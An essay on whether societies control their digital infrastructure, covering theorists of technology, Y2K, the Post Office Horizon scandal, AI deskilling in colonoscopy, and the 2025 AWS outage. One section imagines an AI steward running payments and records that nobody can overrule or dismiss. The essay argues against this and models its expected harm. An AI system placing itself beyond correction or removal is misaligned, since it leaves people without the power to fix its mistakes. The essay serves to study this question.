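People who worry about losing stewardship of digital infrastructure assume that humans have some control over it now and are better off with that control. Some philosophers and engineers hold that nobody has ever controlled technology, so there is no control to lose. Others accept that people can control it but doubt that human control is always good.

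### Ends that adapt to means

In the 1950s, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul made perhaps the best-known case that humans do not control technology. He used the word "technique" for any method people adopt because it is the most efficient known, including bookkeeping and advertising as well as machines. Ellul argued that when people can measure which of two methods works better, picking the better one is hardly a choice. Efficient methods also depend on one another. A factory that runs to the minute needs punctual trains and workers with clocks, and the railway needs standard time. Each step is sensible, but together they take a society in a direction nobody chose.

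Ellul thought that people could accept or reject this process but could not compromise with it. The American political theorist Langdon Winner quotes him in *Autonomous Technology* (1977): "There is no accommodation with technique." One of Ellul's examples was opinion polling. Pollsters can count only the answers that fit their forms, so other opinions are left out of the results even though no one decided to suppress them. Winner had a similar experience when a researcher came to ask about his gas company. He had no opinion of its employees' courtesy until the researcher asked him to rate it. He had strong views on the private ownership of utilities, but the form had no space for them.

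Winner's own contribution was the idea of reverse adaptation, which he explains in a passage that Mars Hill Audio reproduces. In reverse adaptation, people adjust their ends to suit the means they have, rather than choosing means to suit their ends. They come to value speed, efficiency and precise measurement in parts of life where they would once have thought these out of place. The newspaper editors who settle for whatever traffic a social network sends them have adjusted their goal in this way.

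Reverse adaptation could explain how a society loses stewardship without noticing, but it is hard to distinguish from learning. Before the telephone, hardly anyone wanted to talk every day with a sister in another country, and few people would call that new wish a corruption. Even if people would once have rejected a standard, they may have been wrong to reject it. A fairer test is whether they can still discuss the old goal and return to it if they prefer it.

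Winner was less fatalistic than Ellul. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* recounts that he wanted political theorists to ask "What governs?" as well as who governs. By this he meant the constraints that an advanced technological society faces whoever holds office. He later asked in *The Whale and the Reactor* how people can limit technology to match the kind of world they would like to build, which assumes that they can set some limits.

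### Evolution and competition

Ellul wrote about technique almost as though it had a will. A later generation of scholars, the social constructivists, objected that anyone who studies an invention closely finds people with ideas and interests making decisions, and no such force. The first bicycle makers, for example, had competing visions of what a bicycle should be, and nothing guaranteed that today's design would win. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described this dispute in a 2025 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Anyone defending a version of Ellul's conclusion has to explain how people could lack control of technology while making every decision about it.

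In *Are We Losing Control?*, Edward Lee, an engineer who has designed software for 40 years, rejects what he calls digital creationism, the belief that someone deliberately chose every feature of a technology. He borrows an analogy from the French philosopher Alain, who said that boat builders in Brittany copy the fishing boats that come back, while the badly made ones sink, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Programmers likewise copy and modify what already exists. Lee believes that the languages, libraries and search engines they use affect the result more than all their deliberate decisions do. Users then determine which programs survive, and those programs change the users. Lee suggests that Facebook's software might have turned out entirely different if people had been happy to pay for social networking.

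Lee concludes that we are not losing control, because "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have". The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. Lee does not measure how much tools contribute compared with decisions, and even if he is right about their relative contributions, people can influence selection. Dog breeders got the dogs they wanted without designing them, by choosing which ones had puppies. Lee himself compares technology to a supertanker that gentle nudging can redirect, and being able to redirect it counts as control in the sense used here.

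Lee's argument does change how we should try to steer technology. If users shape it as much as designers do, laws aimed only at producers will fall short. He thinks privacy laws have failed for this reason, producing mostly small print and pop-ups while people go on giving their privacy away. He would add public education, along with incentives and penalties that affect how people use technology. He also thinks it naive to expect good outcomes just because every engineer behaves ethically. The two Amazon booksellers with the runaway pricing programs are a small example, since neither had done anything unethical.

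Dafoe's explanation focuses on rival groups more than designers. Several countries may each be free to ignore a new technology, but if one adopts it and gains wealth or military strength, the others must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that country. Technology only opens the door, he says, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". People make real choices, but over the long run competition determines which choices last. He thinks this is why scholars who study single inventions see choice everywhere, while those who study centuries see steady trends.

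His main case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than 200 years, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. After 15 years of upheaval, Japan had a new government that set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Historians dispute how completely the Japanese had given up firearms, but nobody doubts that the arrival of foreign warships meant they could no longer ignore such weapons.

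The same case also counts against a strong determinism, because a society kept to a deliberate choice for two centuries, though it could do so because it was an island and hard to invade. Competition limits control only as far as rivals can punish a choice, which varies a good deal. Dafoe accepts that military competition has weakened in modern times. *No True Scotland* collects cases in which premodern societies took surprisingly different technological paths, as evidence that more paths are viable than people assume. These cases may be weak evidence about a world with global markets. Rivals can also agree to remove a competitive advantage, as governments did when they banned the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer.

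The claim that competition leaves no choice is convenient for any company in a race, and Dafoe now works for one. But he developed the argument as an academic, years before he joined.

### Too early to know, too late to change

Even a government safe from its rivals might not know what to do about a technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its harmful effects well enough to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and other systems depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which leaving costs more than users can or will pay.

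Cars illustrate both sides of Collingridge's dilemma. He recalled that an early British royal commission on motor cars considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem. Exhaust fumes and traffic deaths are now well known, but Americans have built whole cities on the assumption that residents drive, and those cities are hard to make denser.

Dafoe runs into the same difficulties when he considers whether people could redirect history by speeding up safer technologies. They would have to find two workable paths and predict where each would lead, including the later inventions that would grow out of it. Once they had invested money and expertise in one path, turning back would be harder. But one of his examples weakens the first horn of the dilemma. Engineers could in principle have invented the seat belt before the car, because they needed to know only that fast vehicles sometimes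 crash. People can often foresee harms that follow from what a system is for, even when they can't predict its effects on cities or politics.

Because forecasts are unreliable, Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies that they can change cheaply later, and to keep alternatives available. He did not conclude that control was impossible. His dilemma is about cost and timing, so a society has more control if it discovers harm two years sooner or can replace a system for half the price.

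### Control comes in degrees

All these arguments count against the idea that somebody directs technology along a planned course, but they are much weaker against the idea that people have partial control. The philosopher Sven Nyholm distinguishes several aspects of control: whether a thing does what a person wants, how well she understands it, whether she can monitor it, how precisely she can intervene, and whether she can change or stop it. Control can also be more or less robust. For example, a skilled driver can keep control of a car in snow that would make a poor driver skid.

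Different people can have different aspects of control. With a social network, the engineers can adjust the ranking model, outside researchers may understand some of its effects, and a parliament can ban the service but cannot adjust what the feed shows on a given day. If control requires one party to have every aspect in full, then Lee is right that nobody ever had it. Otherwise, people can have more or less control and can lose what they have.

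*Beyond control* (Hipólito and Podosky, 2025) classifies views of AI by two questions: whether people can control it and whether it is free of values. A person who answers yes to both regards AI as a neutral tool, while Ellul's view of technique is close to answering no to both. Another view is that a technology favours some ways of living over others but people can still direct it. The evidence on social networks fits this view best. Hipólito and Podosky argue that stories about AI being out of control distract from governing it. They may be right, since people who believe they never had control have little reason to use any control they do have. But that belief could be true even if it discourages people, so the case for partial control needs an example of people steering a technology after it had become entrenched.

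### The repair before the year 2000

For decades many programmers stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. On 1 January 2000 their programs would read 00 as 1900 and get ages, interest payments and expiry dates wrong. The American programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, but few people acted, partly because they assumed that someone would replace the programs long before 2000. Other programmers copied and built on them, much as Lee describes, until banks, power companies and governments all depended on software with the same fault. At least one expert had foreseen the problem, so the obstacle was not Collingridge's first horn, the difficulty of predicting a technology's effects early. Most organisations took the problem seriously only after the software had become hard to change, which is his second horn.

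In the late 1990s staff repaired the software anyway. They listed their programs, searched the code for dates and changed what they found. The thorough method was to store all four digits of the year. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits and treated low numbers as years from 2000 onward, which postponed the problem for some decades. Engineers then set the clocks forward on test machines to see what broke. Banks also had to test their connections with one another, because a correct program can still fail when another bank sends it a wrong date.

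Organisations did much of this work to protect themselves, but governments coordinated it. In 1998 the US Congress limited the legal risk for companies that shared information about their readiness. National coordinators met at the United Nations, and in 1999 an international centre with World Bank funding began helping them exchange information. Widely quoted estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from 300 to 600 billion dollars, including about 100 billion in the United States.

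Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Pentagon temporarily could not process data from some spy satellites. In Sheffield, a hospital laboratory's computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

People have argued ever since about whether the Y2K repairs were necessary. Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and organisations that did little, Italy being the usual example, came through about as well as those that spent heavily. If the repairs had prevented a disaster, they argued, places that neglected them should have had one. On this view, many organisations could have saved money by fixing only what failed.

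Defenders of the effort answered that engineers had found real faults in testing, some in important systems. Countries that started late often had fewer critical tasks on computers, and they could install software that foreign suppliers had already paid to correct. A US Senate committee concluded in 2000 that the effort had averted a crisis, although the committee had spent two years promoting the effort.

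Nobody can test what would have happened on that date if the faults had been left in. The comparison between countries is good evidence that some of the money was wasted, especially on small systems that people could have fixed in an afternoon. But it gives little support to the idea that the large banks could have left their ledgers alone, because no large banking system tried it.

The repair is evidence of control whichever side is right. Thousands of organisations in many countries set out to change entrenched software by a fixed date and succeeded, which refutes the claim that people never control digital technology. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Everyone knew the deadline and agreed on what a repaired program should do, and nobody profited from the fault. A bank that fixed its software had an advantage over one that did not, so the competition Dafoe describes favoured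 the repair. Steering a technology is much harder when it enriches those who adopt it and harms other people.

### Whose control, over whom

People who fear losing control of AI usually value control because it keeps them safe. Nyholm agrees that losing control is dangerous but objects to the assumption that more control is always better. He uses an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger on a motorway tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeys at once, the passenger has complete control but may cause a pile-up.

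Nyholm's main argument is that the value of control depends on who is controlling whom or what. Many philosophers have valued self-control for its own sake. The Stoics treated it as part of virtue, and Kant considered it part of a person's inner worth. But most people think it wrong in itself for one adult to control another. Nyholm applies both judgments to AI. When a hospital uses an AI system to pursue its own goals, the system extends the hospital's agency, so controlling it is a kind of self-control. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, but he thinks that complete control over a robot that looks and behaves like a human being would still symbolise owning a person. Not having control over such a robot would be unsafe. He therefore proposes not building humanlike robots without a strong reason, such as their use in therapy for autistic children.

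The philosopher Daniela Vacek replied that nobody wants complete control over machines or people. Even a jealous partner does not want to decide how often the other person blinks, and an AI system would save no work if someone had to direct its every step. People want considerable control, and Vacek argued that considerable control over another person is often unobjectionable within the limits of the role that justifies it. The head of a research project may insist that the team meets its deadlines. A teacher may stop a pupil from smoking in class but may not force him to befriend a classmate. Vacek left open whether the owner of a humanlike robot is more like a reasonable employer or a controlling partner.

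Vacek is right that Nyholm's premise is too broad, but her examples are persuasive partly because the people in them have some protection. An employee can resign, and a pupil's parents can complain to the head teacher. Without such protection, the person in charge could ignore the limits of the role.

Nyholm's question about who controls whom applies to payment networks and data centres, though his worry about symbolism hardly does, because they do not look like people. When people depend on infrastructure, whoever controls it also has some control over them. For example, a company that can close a baker's payment account can put him out of business. A society's control over its payments therefore resembles self-control only if the people affected have a share in it, and it resembles control over other people if a few executives have all of it.

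### A steward that nobody can dismiss

Suppose a machine runs a country's payments, networks and public records better than people ever did. Outages are rarer, thieves steal less, and minorities get fairer treatment than they got from human officials. The machine works on behalf of everyone who depends on these systems, considers their complaints and explains its decisions. But nobody can overrule or dismiss it. On the working definition, this country has lost stewardship over its digital infrastructure because the machine is not accountable to anyone, though it is less clear that its people have lost anything worth having.

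On Nyholm's view, the citizens of this country have lost a form of collective self-control, which may be valuable in itself. That gives them some reason to object, but he provides no way to weigh it against fewer outages and fairer treatment. Vacek's examples support a stronger objection. The machine might claim the kind of authority a teacher has, but a teacher's authority ends when pupils leave school, and the machine's would last for the citizens' whole lives.

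Philosophers in the republican tradition have a more direct objection. Philip Pettit, its best-known recent defender, understands freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in a person's life. A slave with a kind master may do as she pleases but is still not free, because she depends on his goodwill. The people under the machine depend on it in the same way, even if it never treats them badly.

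A similar issue arises with personal AI advisers. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) responds to the charge that powerful people could use such advisers to manipulate their users. He answers that his proposed design, if honoured, should rule out interference by third parties. A republican would object that if the makers can stop honouring the design whenever they like, users depend on the makers' goodwill, however well the advisers behave.

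A machine that governed infrastructure would need discretion, because no set of rules would cover every disputed payment or suspicious account. People would therefore be subject to its judgment about what their interests are, as they would be under a kind master. This would be true even if engineers built a machine that could not turn cruel, as a kind master might. Such a machine would be more like a constitution that nobody can amend than like a master only if it did nothing but follow fixed rules.

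Another reply, based on democratic legitimacy, is that knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule, as the philosopher David Estlund has argued. A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to lock his fridge. People who live under the same rules also disagree about what would make those rules better. A payment system that protects privacy more may catch less fraud, and the right balance depends partly on what people care about. Even if voters installed the machine themselves, that would not be enough to make its rule legitimate, because their children would have to live under it without ever having had a vote.

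Some philosophers, such as Richard Arneson, value democracy only for its results. If they are right, a machine that produces better results than a parliament has a better claim to govern. Their view is most plausible where everyone agrees on what a good result is, such as fewer outages. It is much less plausible for decisions about how to balance protecting privacy against preventing fraud, because the machine would have to choose the standard for judging its own results.

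Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want the power to dismiss whoever governs, because it allows people to correct mistakes. Karl Popper argued in the 1940s that political theorists should worry less about who ought to rule and more about how people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. In the thought experiment, the machine governs well by assumption, but real people could not be sure that it did or that it would continue to.

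Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that infrastructure run by people causes 10 units of harm a year and infrastructure run by the machine causes only 2. At the start of each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the machine goes wrong, and from then on it causes 50 units a year. If nobody can dismiss it, the expected harm in year *t* is

**2 × 0.99^t + 50 × (1 − 0.99^t)**

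If people can dismiss the machine, suppose that they do so after one bad year and then go back to running everything themselves.

| Expected harm in | People in charge | Machine that nobody can dismiss | Machine that people can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Year 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Year 20 | 10 | 10.7 | 3.8 |
| Year 50 | 10 | 21.0 | 5.4 |

The machine that nobody can dismiss is the better choice at first, but from year 19 it does more expected harm than people would. The machine that people can dismiss never does more expected harm than they would, and if they sometimes dismiss it by mistake, they lose its benefits but are no worse off than before they had it. This result depends on the risk of failure. If that risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the machine that nobody can dismiss remains the better choice until year 183, which is further ahead than most governments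 plan. Before handing over power, an advocate of this machine would therefore need strong evidence that the risk was tiny, because afterwards it would be too late to act on it.

She could fairly answer that these objections compare a machine with an idealised human government. Human stewards also fail and dominate people. The Dutch officials who wrongly accused thousands of families of benefits fraud worked in a democracy with courts and elections. People who use a social network from outside its home country have no vote on the laws that bind it. The steady 10 units of harm in the table may also hide a small chance that people do something catastrophic. The machine could be a real improvement for someone whom human institutions have always treated badly, and it would be glib to tell her that she had lost her share in self-government if she never had one.

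This answer weakens the case for human control, but not the case for being able to remove whoever is in control. The republican objection applies equally to a dynasty or a company that nobody can remove, and Popper had human rulers in mind. But human rulers grow old, and they need the cooperation of soldiers, clerks and engineers who may refuse to obey. A machine might have neither weakness. The arguments favour any arrangement in which the people who depend on a steward can replace it, including one in which a machine does most of the work. But people can replace the machine only if they can run the infrastructure without it, and after it has served them well for 30 years they may no longer know how.

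## Dependence on systems that a society cannot repair, replace or switch off

People usually lose the ability to manage without a system unintentionally, through a series of decisions that each make sense at the time. One example is the appointment software that began with a dozen dentists and spread to every hospital in the region.

### How reliance becomes lock-in

A hospital adopts booking software because it is faster than a paper diary. For the first year the clerks also keep the diary, in case the software fails. It rarely does, and the duplicate work costs money, so the manager ends it. The clerks who could run a clinic from paper retire, and nobody teaches their successors how to do this. Meanwhile the billing department, the pharmacy and the staff who plan rotas start to rely on the software's data.

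Hospitals prefer the product their neighbours use because it makes transferring patients easier. Smaller makers lose customers until they close or sell to the market leader. A hospital that wants to switch must then pay someone to build a replacement that it could once have bought ready-made, and it is locked in if it cannot or will not pay that much.

A supplier can speed up dependence by storing data in a format that no other program reads. But software that works well can create dependence even if nobody behaves badly, because the better it works, the less reason anyone has to maintain an alternative.

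Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software does 2 units of harm a year through lost bookings and delayed treatment, and that a replacement would do none. Replacing it costs 5 units in the first year but 30 ten years later: the same 5 for the new software, 10 to reconnect everything that relies on the old one, 5 to retrain staff, 6 to run both systems side by side for a while, and 4 to bring a new supplier into the market.

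| | Replace early | Replace late |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacement | 5 | 30 |
| Harm avoided over five years | 10 | 10 |
| Gain or loss over five years | +5 | −20 |
| Years until replacement pays for itself | 2.5 | 15 |

The software is equally harmful in both columns. A manager who refuses to replace it in year ten is acting reasonably, because over five years she would spend 30 units to avoid 10. This calculation illustrates the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

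Her answer depends on counting only five years, though. Over 20 years the software does 40 units of harm, so even late replacement is worthwhile. Some lock-in therefore comes from budgets that cover only a few years. It also depends on who suffers the harm. If half of it falls on patients and the hospital counts only its own half, early replacement saves the hospital 5 units over five years and costs it 5, so the hospital gains nothing by replacing the software. Late replacement would take 30 years to recover its cost. A hospital that had to answer to its patients for all the harm would replace the software sooner.

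### Horizon

The British Post Office took very little account of the harm that its accounting system did to other people. In 1999 it began installing Fujitsu's Horizon system in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches and were contractually liable for losses. Faults in Horizon made it show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up these shortfalls and took many of them to court. More than 900 were wrongfully prosecuted, according to the BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year*.

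The subpostmasters had almost no way to prove that Horizon was wrong. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records that might have provided it. The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted many of the cases itself, so the organisation with the most to lose if Horizon was unreliable decided whether to trust its data. Complaints from hundreds of branches could have alerted the Post Office to a fault, but it treated them as attempts to cover up theft.

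In 2019 Alan Bates and more than 500 other subpostmasters won a High Court case. The judge found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon IT system had caused false shortfalls. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people who had to repay small sums and others who went to prison. Up to 13 people may have killed themselves because of the affair, according to Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*. Parliament passed an Act in 2024 to overturn convictions in bulk. The Act has quashed 611 convictions, and victims had received about £1.44 billion in compensation by the end of January 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress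 system* (2026).

The courts trusted Horizon too much. Within the Post Office, however, Williams found that a number of employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors, and that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". It was convenient for those employees that others treated the computer as authoritative. The inquiry's narrative volumes will make it clearer how far the Post Office's leaders deceived themselves and how far they deceived others. In July 2026, Williams (2026) explained in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still some months from finishing those volumes.

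The Post Office has remained dependent on Horizon since the scandal. Its contract with Fujitsu was due to end in 2023, but the BBC's *Post Office paid Fujitsu £95m to extend Horizon* reports that extensions in 2021 and 2023 took it to April 2025 for £95.6 million. The Post Office justified part of this by saying it could not overcome the technical problems of moving to a new cloud provider. It also tried to build its own replacement, which it expected to finish by March 2024 for £200 million. By the time it gave up, the estimated cost had risen to as much as £2 billion, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation*. A further extension ran to March 2026, and the Post Office has confirmed another, to March 2027, for £41 million before tax. It wants a different company to take over Horizon while it develops a new system.

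The contract extensions are better evidence of lock-in than the tenfold rise in the estimate, which could also be the result of a poor first estimate or a badly run project. Asian Trader reports that the Post Office has spent more than £600 million on extensions since it began looking for other suppliers in 2012. The Post Office had strong reasons to leave its existing supplier and had publicly promised to, but it was still paying to stay 14 years later.

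### Do people lose the skill?

The hospital clerks in the example forget how to use the diary, but it is unclear how quickly skilled people get worse at a task once software helps them with it. Some of the best evidence comes from doctors, because hospitals record the results of their work.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the tool on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and in the three months after. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after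 the change, while the doctors got used to the tool.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. Before the tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the effect.

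The AI tool may not have caused this fall, because doctors were not randomly assigned to start using it and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations as before. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start saw the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. Even with the tool switched on, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, which could mean there were fewer to find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged caution for similar reasons in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). If the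 tool did cause the fall, it would be alarming to see one of that size within a few months among doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without an AI tool, then with one, then without it again. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger in 28.3 per cent of patients before the tool was introduced and in 27.2 per cent after it was removed. Inexperienced doctors found them in 31.9 per cent of patients before and 36.3 per cent after. Neither change was statistically significant.

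Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the tool is gone. The harm would then be more like the inattention of a driver used to a parking sensor than a lost skill. The Norwegian trial also had weaknesses. Some inexperienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14, and two years of practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

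The clerks' skill with a diary was lost mostly because they retired without training anyone, rather than because they forgot it, and neither study tested for this kind of loss. Every doctor in the Polish study had learned to find adenomas by eye. If the next generation learned only with the tool switched on, a health service could lose that skill completely without any individual doctor getting worse. The same could happen in programming as models write more of the code.

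### Accidents that nobody could have pictured

A system can fail in ways that even people who have kept their skills don't understand. The American sociologist Charles Perrow explained why in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He looked at how a system's parts interact and how tightly they are coupled.

In a linear system, such as an assembly line, one step leads to the next, and workers can see where a fault will spread. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot see. Systems also differ in how tightly they are coupled, meaning how little slack they have. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order of the work or substitute one part for another. In a tightly coupled system, one step triggers the next so quickly that a fault spreads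 before anyone can intervene.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear interactions | Assembly lines, post offices | Dams, railways |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, chemical plants |

Perrow thought that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling would sooner or later have accidents in which several small failures combined unexpectedly. He called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. Better management could not fully prevent them, because complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires immediate obedience to a central plan. Adding safety devices may not help either, since each is another part that can interact with the rest.

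Other researchers objected that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for decades with very few serious accidents. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and attributed their safety to constant training and a culture in which junior staff could stop an operation. Critics also pointed out that Perrow had no measure of complexity or coupling, which makes it easy to label a system complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. Perrow himself attributed many famous disasters to ordinary mismanagement. His theory is most useful as a description of one kind of failure, and large computer systems have since provided good examples of it.

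### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, groups its data centres into regions. Late on 19 October 2025, a fault in the Northern Virginia region started an outage that lasted about fourteen and a half hours. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that it disrupted Amazon's video and music streaming, and that it disrupted the messaging app Signal for hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains what happened.

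The fault began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system. It needs hundreds of thousands of records there, and they change constantly as machines join or fail, so software maintains them. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. Each copy works independently in a separate group of data centres, so the others can carry on if one fails.

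Suppose one Enactor started work on plan 10 (the numbers are invented). It checked that plan 10 was newer than the one in force, which was true at the time, but then it ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced more plans, up to plan 50, and a second Enactor quickly applied plan 50 everywhere. The second Enactor then began deleting plans that were much older than its own. Just then the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and, relying on its outdated check, replaced plan 50 with plan 10. The second Enactor deleted plan 10 as obsolete. This left the main address with no machines behind it and prevented any Enactor from applying another plan.

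Amazon's engineers identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the records by hand in a little over two and a half hours. After this repair, the software that manages AWS's physical servers tried to re-establish contact with all the servers it had lost during the outage at once. There were so many that each attempt timed out before it could finish and went back into the queue. AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. After trying several remedies, the engineers limited incoming requests and restarted the management machines in stages.

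A backlog of network settings then meant that new virtual machines started before their network connections were ready. Automatic health checks therefore classed working equipment as faulty and removed it from service. Engineers stopped this by switching off the automatic removal.

The first stage fits Perrow's theory closely. The system had three Enactors to make it safer, and the failure came from an interaction between two of them. It can also accurately be called an ordinary bug, since rechecking the plan's age just before writing it would have prevented the outage, but only by someone who already knows which sequence of events to look for. The later stages show tight coupling, because each service's recovery overloaded the next. Engineers repeatedly made progress by loosening that coupling, either by slowing work down or by turning automation off. Virtual machines already running when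 the outage began kept working throughout because they did not depend on the failed database.

People found the fault, repaired it and explained it publicly, so this was an outage and not a loss of stewardship. AWS then disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix them, which is good evidence that its engineers could still take back control from their own automation. Its customers could only wait, and for nearly three hours they could not even open a support request.

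An earlier failure was harder to repair because the damage was spread across many computers. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but computers that could no longer start were unable to download a correction. The airlines, hospitals and banks affected had little in common except that they had bought protection from CrowdStrike. Their staff had to go from one computer to the next, often deleting the faulty file by hand.

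### Sovereign states and their citizens

Governments worry about deliberate interruptions as well as accidents. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, and he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the court later decided to move to open-source office software from Germany. Officials elsewhere in Europe concluded that a supplier's home government might be able to switch off their systems too.

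Digital sovereignty is a state's ability to decide how the digital infrastructure it depends on is developed and deployed, without a foreign government or company being able to overrule it or cut it off. A state can pursue this by buying from domestic companies, using software it may freely change, or keeping data and skilled staff in the country.

A state can gain digital sovereignty without giving its citizens any say over the technology they use, as Russia has done. Russians had long relied on foreign messaging apps, especially WhatsApp, owned by the American company Meta. In June 2025 President Vladimir Putin signed a law to create a national messenger, and the government chose Max, made by the Russian company VK. In August the communications regulator began restricting voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, saying that fraudsters and terrorists used them. From September, sellers had to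 install Max on new phones. The Russian state became less dependent on a company it could not command, but its citizens gained no power over how Max develops or what VK does with their messages, and they found it harder to use other apps.

Russians had been able to choose between several apps whose owners did not all answer to the same government. That choice gave them some protection from each owner, although they had never had a vote in how WhatsApp was run either.

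Digital sovereignty can still benefit citizens despite this case. A parliament can't give people a say over a payment system if a foreign supplier can ignore the parliament, so in a democracy, sovereignty may be necessary for stewardship. But it is not sufficient, because it does not make anyone accountable to the people who depend on the system. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the Post Office could stop using Fujitsu without giving subpostmasters a better way to challenge the next system's records of their accounts.

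### Why not rely on specialists?

Most people also get almost everything they need by depending on others. A patient cannot remove her own appendix, and her surgeon could not grow his own food. Neither has lost control of anything that matters to them, and both achieve far more than they could alone. On this view, a society that lets Amazon run its servers is continuing the division of labour, and complaining about it makes no more sense than complaining that few people can bake bread.

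Chin and colleagues give this view some support by arguing that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. The Amazon outage also supports it, because specialists found an obscure fault within an hour in the middle of the night, which a hospital with two technicians could hardly have done. InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage prompted discussions about leaving the public cloud. But the outage alone doesn't justify leaving, because customers would need to compare it with how often their own servers would have failed.

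Surgeons are safe to depend on for reasons that do not apply to every specialist. There are many surgeons, they train successors, and one surgeon's mistake does not disable the others. Outsiders can also compare their results, so a patient can learn that a hospital has an unusually high death rate without understanding surgery. Users of Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, had none of these protections. There was one supplier, every branch ran the same software, and the people best placed to know that it was unreliable insisted it was reliable.

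Relying on specialists is therefore easier to defend for an individual than for a whole society. The baker does not need to know how to repair the payment network, as long as somebody does and is accountable to people like him. If the only people who can repair it work for one company, and nobody else can judge their work or take it over, society can only guess whether they will be reliable in the future. Reliability also makes the problem harder to notice. The hospital in the example gave up its diary because the software worked.

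### Keeping the way out open

The most obvious remedy is a manual fallback, such as paper forms in a hospital or cash in a bakery, but this works only for small volumes. Amazon's engineers could repair a few records by hand, but no team could maintain hundreds of thousands that way, and a bank cannot process millions of payments on paper. A fallback for a large system therefore has to be a simpler system that covers only what people cannot do without. In 2025, Sweden's central bank agreed with banks and retailers on such a plan, under which shops selling food, medicine and fuel would accept cards during a network failure. The terminal would store the payments and send them later. The shop or bank would take on some risk of fraud, which is tolerable for a few days of groceries.

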